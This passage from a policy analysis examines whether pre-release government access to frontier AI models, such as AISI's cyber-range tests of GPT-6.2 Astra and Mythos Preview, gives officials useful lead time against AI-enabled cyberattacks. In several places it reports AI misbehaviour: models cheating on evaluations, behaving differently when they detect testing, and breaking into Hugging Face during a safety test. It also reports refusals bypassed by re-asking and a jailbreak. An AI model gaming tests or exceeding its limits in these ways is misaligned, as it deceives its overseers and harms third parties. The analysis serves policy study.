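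The timing is clearer for GPT-6.2 Astra, which AISI finished testing on 13 November, a few days before OpenAI launched it. To solve Zero Energy, a model had to produce the correct hash, or scrambled form, of an administrator's password, so the testers could tell almost at once that it had succeeded. Officials could therefore have known the main result before launch, but only by a few days. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that Britain's Prime Minister had the findings before his 30 November speech on AI. By then the model had been on the market for nearly two weeks.

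Here too, the developer itself announced the main finding. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" at launch, and AISI later said that its results supported the rating. The testing gave officials a few days' head start and much better evidence of what the rating meant in practice.

### Tests as forecasts

Officials with early access to models can still fail to predict what those models will do, although supporters often say that such access lets them see what is coming. Zero Energy, a cyber range, is an example. AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review its design. It had stronger defences than The Last Ones and, unlike that range, no route that the designers had deliberately left open. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in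 five hours*.

GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve out of twelve is much harder to attribute to luck than three out of ten, and at the same 95% level it implies a true success rate above about 74%. GPT-6 Astra, available since September, solved it in all 11 runs that finished. If AISI first used the range in November, customers had been using a model with this ability, behind safeguards, for about two months before AISI measured the ability.

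AISI had pre-release access, expert staff and its own trend data. Even so, cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* reports that progress in 2026 outran AISI's forecasts, although it kept revising them upwards. This partly supports the first premise, since officials reading public trends would hardly have predicted the jump better than AISI did. Only a test, by AISI or by OpenAI, could reveal the jump, and only once a model that had made it existed, so the warning came very late.

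Testing one model also gives officials little information about its successor. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, while the next model in the table of results, GPT-6 Astra, never failed a completed run. AISI similarly cautioned, in its work on open-weight models, that the gap it had measured did not predict whether future open-weight models would match the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

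Weak elicitation can also hide capabilities from testers. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task when it calculates time horizons, so that it can compare results over time, and acknowledges that this understates what the models can do. On the ranges, where the limit was 100 million, performance was still improving when the tokens ran out. AISI also found that raising the limit changes how fast the frontier appears to move, so the doubling times depend partly on how many tokens the testers allow. De Zoete's institute called the Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*.

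Tests can also overstate ability. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) explains that a mistake in Zero Energy's router let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. The range had automated protection but no security team to respond to an attack. AISI has also found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a success may not always show the skill the testers meant to measure. Models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

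Testers are also running out of hard tasks. The longest task in AISI's narrow suite would take an expert 12 hours. Without the token limit, the latest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon for them. METR likewise said in May 2026 that its estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. When a model passes every task, officials can't tell from its score whether it is slightly or vastly better than the previous one.

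Replacing a test that has become too easy takes time. AISI needed five months to build Zero Energy, and if cyber time horizons still doubled every 4.7 months, they would slightly more than double in that time. To detect the next jump, testers have to design tests for models well beyond any they have seen, which AISI thought it had done.

Tests that record partial progress give somewhat better warning than pass-or-fail tests. Before any model finished The Last Ones, AISI could see how many of the 32 steps each one completed, and Opus 4.6's average of 16 suggested that a full attack might not be far off. Zero Energy's pass mark didn't show partial progress, so a model that failed to produce the password hash could have been one step away or many.

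## How much time a pre-release window adds

The argument's second premise is that officials learn of a capability early enough to use that knowledge. They have until the people who would misuse the capability can get hold of it, which could be launch day or most of a year later. AISI finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra only a few days before OpenAI launched it, which sounds like too little time if launch day is the deadline.

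The access window is therefore different from the lead time. The access window is the number of days between the start of government access and release. The lead time is how long officials have to prepare, from the day they learn of a capability to the day its misuse could become widespread. A 30-day access window might give officials 20 days of lead time or 200, depending on how quickly the capability spreads.

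### From training to misuse

After a developer finishes training a model, its staff usually start using it, often weeks before outsiders hear of it. Government testers get access later, test the model and write up their findings, which then have to reach officials who can act on them. The developer releases the model, and over the following months other developers catch up. Eventually one of them publishes a comparable model that anyone can download and run without safeguards.

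Count the release as day 0. Let w be the length of the access window, and e the number of days it takes to test the model and report. Officials then learn of the capability on day −w + e. Let d be the diffusion lag, the time between a model's release and the day its dangerous capability is widely available to people who would misuse it. With early access, the lead time is

d − (−w + e) = d + w − e.

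Without early access, officials have to find out after release, from the developer's announcement or from tests of the product. If that takes e₀ days, their lead time is d − e₀. Access gains them the difference:

(d + w − e) − (d − e₀) = w − e + e₀.

Pre-release access adds the same number of days whether the capability spreads in a week or a year, because the diffusion lag cancels out. The table gives the gain for windows of 14, 30 and 90 days, the lengths discussed during the drafting of Executive Order 14409.

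| Access window | Gain if e = 10 and e₀ = 0 | Gain if e = 10 and e₀ = 10 | Gain if e = 28 and e₀ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 4 days | 14 days | None |
| 30 days | 20 days | 30 days | 2 days |
| 90 days | 80 days | 90 days | 62 days |

In the first column of gains, the developer publishes everything relevant on release day, so the gain is the window minus the ten days of testing. In the second, the developer publishes nothing useful, and officials without early access would have to do the same ten days of testing after release, so the gain is the whole window. Most real cases probably fall between the two, because developers announce a good deal but officials want to check it.

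The last column assumes a more thorough test lasting 20 working days, or about 28 calendar days. According to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, this is the minimum that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI considers appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk. A test that long uses up nearly all of a 30-day window. It takes longer than a 14-day window, but the gain is then zero rather than negative because officials would still hear from the developer on release day.

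Each day testers spend confirming a result shortens officials' lead time by a day. Testers can reduce this delay by reporting a clear success, such as the recovered password hash in Zero Energy, the same afternoon and sending the harder judgements later. But e also includes the wait for staff and computing power, and the time a report takes to reach someone with a budget. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said that CAISI had far less of both staff and computing power than the big companies (Gold, 2026, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*). A government that wants more lead time could therefore hire more testers instead of asking for a longer window, since cutting e by five days adds as much lead time as lengthening w by five.

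### Which responses the extra days save

Some responses help only once they are complete. A half-written patch protects nobody. If such a response takes T days, officials without early access finish in time when T is no more than d − e₀. With access, they finish in time when T is no more than d + w − e. The window therefore makes the difference only when

d − e₀ < T ≤ d + w − e.

A 30-day window with e = 10 and e₀ = 0 gains 20 days. If the capability is open to misuse on release day (d = 0), officials without access have no time to prepare, while officials with access have 20 days, which is enough to finish a patch that takes two weeks.

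If the capability takes 120 days to spread after release, officials have 120 days to prepare without early access and 140 with it. In either case, the two-week patch is now ready in time and a year-long programme is late. Early access makes a difference only for a project that takes between 121 and 140 days. Hardly anyone can plan a four-month government project to within 20 days, so officials would seldom know beforehand whether the window would matter. They might gain as much time by starting promptly on the day of release.

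Other responses help even when only partly finished. In an invented example, an agency can secure 1% of a country's water plants each day. With d = 0, the same 20 days raise the share of plants protected by the time attackers have the capability from 0% to 20%. With d = 60, they raise it from 60% to 80%. With d = 120, the agency finishes either way, so the extra days add nothing. Gradual work therefore benefits more from a modest head start than all-or-nothing projects do, unless there is already enough time to finish.

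All this makes d the most important number for judging a window, even though it drops out of the formula for the gain.

### How long capabilities take to spread

The usual evidence for d is the lag between the best closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's own service, and the best open-weight ones. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated that this lag averaged four months from January to late May 2026. For each day in that period, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not clearly better. They treated the closed model as not clearly better if the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of simulated re-runs of the benchmark data. When they instead required the open model to have the higher estimated score, the lag grew to six months.

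Epoch's figure covers general ability, and the gap in hacking could be different. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which AISI published in July 2026, compared two Chinese open-weight models with earlier closed models. On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro about as well as one released five months before it. On the 32-step network attack, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI treats results from its simulated networks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. In 2025 AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months.

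Other estimates are similar. The Decoder reports that Lyptus found a lag of about 5.7 months on offensive cyber tasks. In October 2026, Epoch's researchers put the cyber lag at six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Four to seven months is about 120 to 210 days. A 30-day window that gains 20 days would lengthen that period by between a tenth and a sixth.

The true lag may be longer than that. Developers of open-weight models seem to tune them more heavily to public benchmarks, and the models do worse on private ones. *How far behind are open models?* compared the two kinds of benchmark and concluded that public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also warns that the gap can be overstated, because researchers often run open models through outside hosting companies whose faults can lower the scores.

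Another problem is that these studies measure the lag backwards, from today's open model to the older closed model it matches. Officials who have just tested a new closed model want to know how long others will take to match it. The two figures agree while progress is steady but differ after a capability jump. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on cyber benchmarks. If open-weight models stayed four to seven months behind the old trend, they would need 11 to 14 months to match Mythos Preview.

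That is only a projection, and an open-weight developer could make a jump of its own. But the British and American test of Kimi K3 fits the projection. According to The Decoder, the model beat GLM-5.2 but stayed well behind the American leaders. This complicates the case for access, because officials have most to learn from a test when a model makes a jump, but that may also be when the open-weight lag is longest and a few extra weeks matter least.

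Once an open-weight model catches up, safeguards and price do little to stop an attacker. Kimi K3's safeguards blocked neither exploit development nor offensive operations in that test. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again. AISI estimated that one long attempt at a cyber range cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the closed models they were catching up to.

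### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the policy researcher Helen Toner called this period an "adaptation buffer". It is the limited time between a capability appearing in frontier models and becoming widely available, when a government knows what bad actors will soon be able to do and can build defences. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) had already made a broader case for adaptation as a complement to controls on the models themselves.

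Toner points out that the price of training the very best model keeps rising, but the price of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly once somebody has reached it. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown attribute this fall to cheaper hardware and more efficient algorithms, which let more actors train a model of a given standard over time. If a model at some level of ability can help a novice attack a power grid, permanently keeping that level out of the wrong hands would take ever more intrusive controls. Toner expects those controls to fail, so she would rather use the time before the ability spreads.

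Toner's buffer is close to lead time in the formula, and she suggests two ways to lengthen it. Developers can hold back openly available equivalents, which increases d, or governments and companies can get better at forecasting specific capabilities, so the buffer starts sooner. Pre-release access is a rather weak form of the second, because testers can't examine a model until it exists. Toner thought in 2025 that the forecast was already clear for models that help novices make known pathogens, so the buffer for that danger had begun without anyone waiting for a particular release. A government that acted on that forecast would have gained far more than 30 days.

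The measures Toner lists also tend to be large projects, such as reworking the security of critical infrastructure and developing a universal flu vaccine. A 30-day window would give governments little more time for work on this scale than a 14-day one. Toner acknowledges that the buffer may be too short or the adaptations too hard, and that a new technique might suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking. Testing the next closed model would give no warning of that.

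### If the capability spreads at once

The open-weight lag is a reasonable estimate of d only if the closed model stays under its developer's control. If somebody steals the weights or bypasses the safeguards, attackers don't have to wait for an open model to catch up.

Developers plan for the theft of model weights. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists measures to protect weights among the components of their published policies. Safeguards against misuse can also fail, as AISI's jailbreak of GPT-5.5 showed. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which is on general sale, has the same underlying model as Mythos 5.1, which only selected American organisations can use. A layer of blocks keeps ordinary customers from using the restricted abilities.

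A single failure doesn't always bring d to zero. A state that stole a model would probably keep it to itself, so a dangerous actor would have the capability, but it wouldn't be widespread. A jailbreak posted online could reach thousands of people within hours, but it might work only until the developer patched it.

If d is close to zero, access becomes much more valuable, because the window provides nearly all the time officials have to respond. Officials who see a one-in-five chance of that, and otherwise expect 120 days, should count the benefit to a two-week response only in that one case in five. They can also use the testing period to improve their estimate. If testers break the safeguards in an afternoon, officials should plan for a short d. If weeks of attempts fail, they can worry somewhat less.

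The lead time is shorter if thieves take the weights and spread them before the planned release. If they do this 25 days early, d is −25. With a 30-day window and ten days of testing, the lead time is then −5 days, so officials read the report five days after the weights have spread.

### How long testers have had

Actual pre-release windows are mostly shorter than 30 days. The table covers models released in 2025 and 2026 and draws on Miclchen's record of evaluation times published by developers and testers. An AI model did much of the work of compiling the record, with spot checks and corrections by a person. Many evaluations are missing because nobody disclosed how long they took.

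| Model and release date | Tester | Recorded time | Time left before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | METR | 4 weeks of access | 6 days after preliminary results |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | AISI | Access 7 days before launch | No public figure |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | AISI | 8 days of testing | About 3 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | CAISI | 1 week | No public figure |
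| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days | No public figure |
| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | CAISI | 1 week | No public figure |
| GPT-5.5, 23 April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity group | 8 days of testing | 14 days |

METR got access to GPT-5 four weeks before release and had preliminary results after 22 days. With w = 28 and e = 22, an official who received those results immediately would have had them six days before the public, if OpenAI published the same information at launch. METR is a private organisation, so somebody would also have had to pass the findings to the government.

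AISI had three working days with Opus 4.6 before its February release. GLM-5.2 matched it on AISI's narrow tasks in June, a diffusion lag of about four months. A one-week testing window could give officials results at most a week before launch, so early access added only days to that lead time.

OpenAI's testing windows used to be longer. GPT-4 had six months of testing, but by April 2025 some people testing the company's o3 model had only days, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. One tester called this "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. METR, however, said its work on o3 and a smaller model took three weeks. More than a year later, in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers say they get days where they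 once had weeks.

Sometimes a government gets no pre-release window, as happened to AISI with Mythos 5.1. By October the White House had dropped its request that AISI wait for American authorities to test new models first, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). A foreign government that has to wait for American testing can lose most of its window even when the developer is willing to give it access.

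Apollo Research's experience with Opus 4.6 is the clearest example of how short access limits testing. Apollo, a private group that tests whether models deceive their users or developers, received one version twelve days before launch and another two days later, but had less time to test than those dates suggest. It concluded that the experiments it needed would take a significant amount of time, and gave no formal assessment. In the formula, e was longer than w, so nobody learned before release what those experiments would have shown.

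More days would not have solved every problem. Testers told Axios that they often share a single connection to the model with a cap on its use, so they run out of queries before they run out of time. And when METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated so often that the result depended on how the testers treated the cheating. Its time horizon (at a 50% success rate) was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered none of its figures robust. With a much longer window, METR might have been able to build tasks that were harder to cheat on.

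### Access from the start of internal use

Some testers think it is a mistake to count the window back from release. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, wrote that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm", since a misaligned model could do damage during training or internal tests. In a recent example reported by Axios, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety test in July 2026. Notice before release does not help anyone prepare for harm that happens earlier.

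For the narrower purpose of preparing for misuse, access from the first day of internal use is equivalent to a pre-release window of a particular length, w. Mythos Preview shows how long that window might be. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says an early version became available to staff on 24 February 2026. Anthropic announced the model 42 days later, on 7 April. Testers who started on the first day and needed ten days would have reported on 6 March, 32 days before the announcement. With the same ten days of testing, a 30-day window would have gained 20 days and a 14-day window four.

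A 90-day window would have gained even more time, 80 days, but it would have had to begin on 7 January, 48 days before Anthropic's staff had even an early version. To comply, the company would have had to hand over an unfinished model or postpone the announcement by about seven weeks. A long fixed window can therefore delay a release even under an access-only mandate, which gives officials no power to delay one. Access from the start of internal use avoids this, because the developer can still release the model whenever it likes.

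A testing rule that isn't tied to release would also cover models that stay inside the company. Under a rule tied to release, a developer could use a powerful model internally for a year and have no obligation to the government until it set a launch date. During that year, its staff could leak the weights and its rivals could build equally capable models.

However, the first internal version of a model is seldom the last, so an early test can falsely reassure officials, as AISI's first result for Mythos Preview might have done. Testers would have to repeat much of the work before release, and a small team might test fewer models. More people would also have access to an unreleased model for longer, which increases the risk of theft.

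Testing in stages is a sensible compromise. AISI has suggested testing when a model in training overtakes the previous best on general benchmarks, and again after major updates or when outside advances make a released model more capable. Early involvement has some precedent. Anthropic gave CAISI and AISI several early versions of the classifiers that guard its models, and both agencies looked for weaknesses in them before deployment.

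Judging by Mythos Preview, requiring testing from the start of internal use would give governments more time than a pre-release window of two weeks or a month, and would be more practical than a window of three months. But one model is weak evidence, and the gap between internal use and release could be much shorter for a routine update. The rule would also be harder to enforce, because officials would have to take the company's word for when its staff began using the model, while a release is public.

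## Preparing cyber defences

The argument's third premise is that officials can do something useful in the days that early access gives them. This is most likely to be true in computer security, because programmers can sometimes repair a flaw within hours. The launch of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 is a good test. American officials heard about the model's hacking ability before the public did, and several governments then tried to prepare their banks, businesses and essential services for it.

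### How governments responded to Mythos Preview

Anthropic briefed senior US officials on what the model could do in attack and defence before any outside organisation received it, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic’s Glasswing initiative raises questions for US cyber operations* (2026). It spoke with CAISI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend American banks, power plants and other infrastructure. The news site NCT repeats an Axios report from 29 March that Anthropic was privately warning officials about large-scale cyberattacks. If this second-hand report is right, some officials had at least nine days' notice.

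Government organisations also tested the model before its release. Anthropic's system card doesn't name them or say when they got access, so it doesn't show how much notice AISI had.

| Date in 2026 | Days from launch | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | −42 | Anthropic's staff start using an early version |
| Before 7 April | Unknown | Government organisations test the model; Anthropic briefs US officials |
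| 7 April | 0 | Anthropic announces the model and restricts it to selected organisations |
| Mid-April at the latest | About a week | The US Treasury and Federal Reserve meet the heads of large banks |
| 15 April | 8 | UK ministers publish an open letter to businesses |
| 22 April | 15 | The UK security minister announces £90 million for cyber resilience |
| 7 and 8 May | 30 and 31 | Anthropic briefs the chief information officers of US federal agencies |
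| 2 June | 56 | Anthropic extends access to about 150 more organisations |

Most of the visible response came after the launch. Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat briefings with agency CIOs last month* (2026) reports that federal agencies' chief information officers got their briefing a month afterwards. Some of them may have heard earlier through other channels. But if they always found out that late, a 30-day window would end before they heard.

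According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), CISA still had no access to Mythos Preview two weeks after the launch, although the NSA was using the model and CAISI was reportedly testing it. CISA was the American agency that most needed access, because infrastructure operators have often looked to it to tell them which threats to deal with first. It had lost more than a third of its staff, and its acting director told lawmakers that its resources were "more limited than I would like." The administration was also in a legal fight with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply-chain risk. Officials elsewhere in government knew about the coming threats, but CISA, which could have told water companies how to respond, had only been briefed.

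Banks had a similar problem. Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, summoned the heads of the largest American banks to discuss the model, and the Bank of Canada held its own meeting. In Britain, the Bank of England, the Treasury, the financial regulator and the NCSC planned to brief banks, insurers and exchanges within days, according to The Next Web's *UK banks get their Mythos briefing within days*. Anthropic intended to offer the model to British financial institutions the following week. Yet at the end of May the Bank of England's governor said that UK banks had not yet worked out access, as Kutler and Weldon (2026) report in *Anthropic's Mythos*. Without access, UK banks couldn't use the model to check their own systems for the flaws they had been warned it could find.

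The British open letter shows most clearly what government testing added. In *AI cyber threats* (2026), technology minister Kendall and security minister Jarvis cited AISI's finding that Mythos Preview was substantially more capable at cyber offence than any model AISI had previously tested, and its estimate that capabilities were doubling every four months. Without AISI, ministers would have had to rely on a company's description of its own product.

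But the estimate was close to the 4.7 months AISI had calculated in February, before Anthropic announced anything. The ministers also acknowledged that they wanted businesses to take the same steps as for traditional threats: discuss cyber risk at board level, get certified for basic protections, and sign up for the NCSC's warnings. They could have sent much the same letter in early March. The launch probably made businesses more likely to read it, which is a reason to wait, but that reason has nothing to do with access.

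A week later, Ofcom, the communications regulator, told operators of essential services that AISI's evaluation showed Mythos Preview was "incrementally more capable" at exploiting vulnerabilities. The ministers had written "substantially". Both descriptions are defensible, because AISI found the model much closer to its rivals on single tasks than on long attacks, but an operator who received both letters could reasonably have been unsure how worried to be.

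### What Project Glasswing contributed

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on the same day as Mythos Preview. It gave the model to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, so that they could find flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. Anthropic offered up to $100 million worth of free use.

Anthropic wrote in a progress report on 22 May, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that the partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity after a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems and rated 400 of them high or critical.

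None of this depended on government testing of the model. The partners had the model, the source code and staff who could change that code, whereas government testers had the model but don't maintain browsers. Anthropic says the decision to restrict access came from its own finding that the model could discover and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, and it doesn't credit officials.

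Suppose Anthropic had instead put the model on general sale on 7 April, and an access-only mandate had given officials 30 days' notice. Officials would have received the model on 8 March and had 20 days left after ten days of testing. They would have known that it could break into browsers. But Mozilla would have needed the model or a list of the flaws to fix Firefox, and the mandate would have provided neither. Officials would have had to search Firefox themselves and send Mozilla the results, or persuade Anthropic to share the model with Mozilla. Attackers could have started trying to get past the model's safeguards on 7 April.

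The restricted release gave defenders the model and more time to use it. On 22 May, 45 days after partners got access, Anthropic still hadn't put a model of that class on general sale. Anyone who cites Mythos Preview as proof that early access works should say whose access they mean, because most of the repairs on record came from giving software makers access, which an access-only mandate doesn't do.

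The two kinds of access later became harder to separate. Anthropic enlarged Glasswing in June after working for several weeks with the US government and others, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that by October the company was vetting members of the successor programme with the government. Executive Order 14409 also has developers and officials choose "trusted partners" together. A law that copied that part of the order would probably do more for cyber defence than one that only gave officials access to the model.

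Even under restricted release, unauthorised users can still gain access through partners. On 22 April Reuters reported that unauthorised users had reached Mythos through an outside vendor's systems, according to Cal-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's cybersecurity centre. Anthropic said it had cut off their access.

It is also unclear how large a head start Glasswing gave. The security technologist Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). The firm Aisle reproduced some of Mythos's discoveries with older, cheaper models. Schneier accepts, however, that finding a flaw is different from turning it into an attack.

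The evidence for a jump in capability is stronger for exploiting flaws than for finding them. In an Anthropic test that left out some of Firefox's main defences, Opus 4.6 exploited a set of the browser's flaws only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so reliably. If Schneier is right about finding flaws, attackers could already have found many of the same ones, so defenders had good reason to hurry even before anyone tested Mythos Preview.

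### How long repairs take

After a model finds a flaw, somebody has to confirm that it is real, report it to the maintainers and write a patch, which users then have to install. If testing takes ten days, windows of 14, 30 and 90 days leave 4, 20 and 80 days for all of this. The table compares those periods with times and deadlines from 2026, taken from the ministers' letter, Anthropic's progress report and the October and November editions of Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026), a computer security column.

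| Step | Time | 14-day window (4 left) | 30-day window (20 left) | 90-day window (80 left) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome blocks certificates with compromised keys | Under 2 hours | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| UK ministers write to businesses after the Mythos launch | 8 days | Too long | Fits | Fits |
| Maintainers patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview (average) | 14 days | Too long | Fits | Fits |
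| Anthropic's deadline for makers to fix serious flaws, from January 2027 | 30 days | Too long | Too long | Fits |
| Average patch, plus the customary 45 days for users to install it | 59 days | Too long | Too long | Fits |
| Usual deadline for makers to fix a reported flaw | 90 days | Too long | Too long | Too long |

The average patch time of 14 days is probably too optimistic. When Anthropic published that figure, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws the company had reported. The average presumably counts only completed patches, and easy ones tend to be finished first.

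Users may not have 45 days to install a patch either, because a patch shows attackers where the flaw was. Hackaday reports that Project Zero, Google's bug-hunting team, now considers it reasonable to assume that attackers need no time between a patch and an attack. The team is dropping the extra 30 days it used to allow for installation. It will also cut its deadline for makers to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028.

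If Project Zero is right, a patch released during the access window could set off attacks before the model is on sale. Operators would need to be ready to install the patch the day it came out, so officials would have to warn them beforehand.

Maintainers have fixed only a small share of the flaws that Anthropic reported in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, has followed Anthropic's public ledger of these flaws. The last two rows below use his counts from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) and VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

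| Date in 2026 | Days from launch | Flaws counted | Fixed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 45 | 530 serious flaws reported to maintainers | 75 | 14% |
| 8 September | 154 | 2,736 findings in the ledger | 202 | 7% |
| 2 November | 209 | 7,349 findings in the ledger | 217 | 3% |

The share fell because Anthropic added findings to the ledger much faster than maintainers fixed them, and many of the additions were recent. The ledger may also omit some repairs. In September, it listed 202 patches, while Anthropic's dashboard listed 421. Even the higher figure is small compared with the 26,153 possible flaws that the company's models had found by then.

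Garrity measures the fixes against all the findings, including those nobody had yet checked, and calls the result a "staggering failure", which seems too harsh. The table covers only open-source software, while Glasswing's partners say they found at least 129,000 verified flaws in four months. CNA doesn't report how many of those the partners fixed, but Mozilla's record suggests that a well-staffed company can move fast. Anthropic says businesses using Claude Opus 4.7, a public model, to repair their own code patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

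Volunteers have less time, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Many of the reports they receive are also wrong or unimportant. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's open-source scanner. They confirmed six and rated them all low severity. Among flaws rated by both Claude and a project's maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

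An early warning is most useful to a company that controls its own code and can send updates straight to users, as a browser maker can. It is much less useful to a few volunteers who maintain a library used in thousands of products and may already have a hundred other warnings to deal with.

### What officials can do in a few weeks

AISI's tests on simulated networks don't produce a list of flaws in real products. Officials who know only a model's general capabilities can still, within two or three weeks, issue emergency orders, change what they monitor and warn operators.

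Emergency orders to install patches have to be selective. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in its October 2026 batch, after nearly 1,000 in September, which was already about ten times the normal number (Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026)). An agency can hardly order its staff to install 1,400 patches at once, but it can order a few dozen, and attackers use very few of the flaws. By late October, only 26 of Microsoft's had been added that year to CISA's catalogue of flaws under active attack.

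Early access could help officials choose which updates to prioritise. A catalogue of past attacks doesn't show which flaws a new model will tend to exploit, but testing can. When Anthropic had Mythos Preview attack Firefox, almost every successful attempt used the same two flaws. Both had already been patched, but if officials see a similar pattern in software whose users are slow to update, they can tell those users which update to install immediately. This wouldn't be a complete defence, because the model could still exploit other flaws when testers removed those two.

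Rushing out patches also carries risks. Experts and US officials suspect that rushed patches caused a recent string of outages at airlines, banks and workplaces, according to a Reuters report that Hackaday cites. An agency that orders an emergency update because of a test result should take into account the systems the update may break.

Defenders can sometimes change a setting faster than they can install a patch. In November 2026 researchers disclosed a serious flaw in Java, a system that runs programs on many servers. To remove the flaw, administrators had to find and replace every vulnerable copy of Java, including those bundled inside other software. Until then, they could disable the faulty code with a single start-up option.

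Monitoring is also quick to change. After testing Mythos Preview, AISI recommended comprehensive logging, along with security updates and strict access controls. AISI's simulated networks had no security team monitoring them, so a team on a real network might detect the model. Testers could give security teams records of how the model moved between machines, so that they have specific activity to look for.

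Warning operators takes days, as the British letters showed, and the main danger is that word of a flaw leaks. The firm that found the Java flaw had to publish early for this reason, as it had a month before with a flaw in PHP, which runs many websites. Java's makers released fixes the same afternoon, but a water company with no patch to install would have been in a worse position.

Replacing old equipment takes longer than any of the three windows. A security executive explained in Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) that the computers that control ships, phone masts and water plants are harder to patch than a laptop. In October 2026 attackers forced the refrigeration at around 700 French supermarkets into defrost. VulnCheck later found 14 flaws in one of the four families of controllers involved, including a master password built into the product,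 and each flaw gave an attacker full control. An owner can take such a controller off the internet in an afternoon, but replacing it in every shop means buying new equipment and sending somebody to fit it.

Hiring is slow as well. CISA couldn't have replaced a third of its workforce in the 42 days between Mythos Preview's first internal use and its launch. The nominee for CISA director had been waiting more than a year for Senate confirmation.

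Large programmes take longer still. At a conference on 22 April, the British security minister announced £90 million for cyber resilience, a pledge for big companies to sign that summer, and plans for a national system that would use AI to find and fix flaws, which he called a "generational endeavour" (Jarvis (2026), in *Security Minister’s speech to CYBERUK 2026*). Thirty days' notice of one model would barely change when that system is finished.

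### Flaws that an agency might keep

An agency that finds a flaw early can report it to the software's maker, which protects everyone who uses the program, or keep it secret and use it to break into an adversary's network. American agencies already stockpile exploits, according to Nextgov/FCW. A source familiar with several intelligence agencies told the outlet that, after the Mythos announcement, the agencies wanted secure code but also wanted to use AI to find network vulnerabilities.

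Morgan Adamski, a former executive director of US Cyber Command, expects "a real equity conversation" about this. "Equities" are the competing interests that parts of a government have in the same software flaw. Agencies that use the flaw to spy or attack want it left open, while those that protect domestic networks want it fixed. Officials have to weigh these interests because governments and their adversaries often run the same software. Adamski pointed out that if America exploits something in an adversary's network, it must also be able to defend its own infrastructure against the same thing.

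Suppose a secret software flaw is worth $20 million to an intelligence agency over the next year, and an attack through it would cost domestic companies $500 million. Keeping the flaw secret makes financial sense only if the chance that somebody else finds and uses it is below 4%. At 2% the expected loss is $10 million, so the agency keeps the flaw secret, but at 10% the expected loss is $50 million and the agency should tell the software's maker about it.

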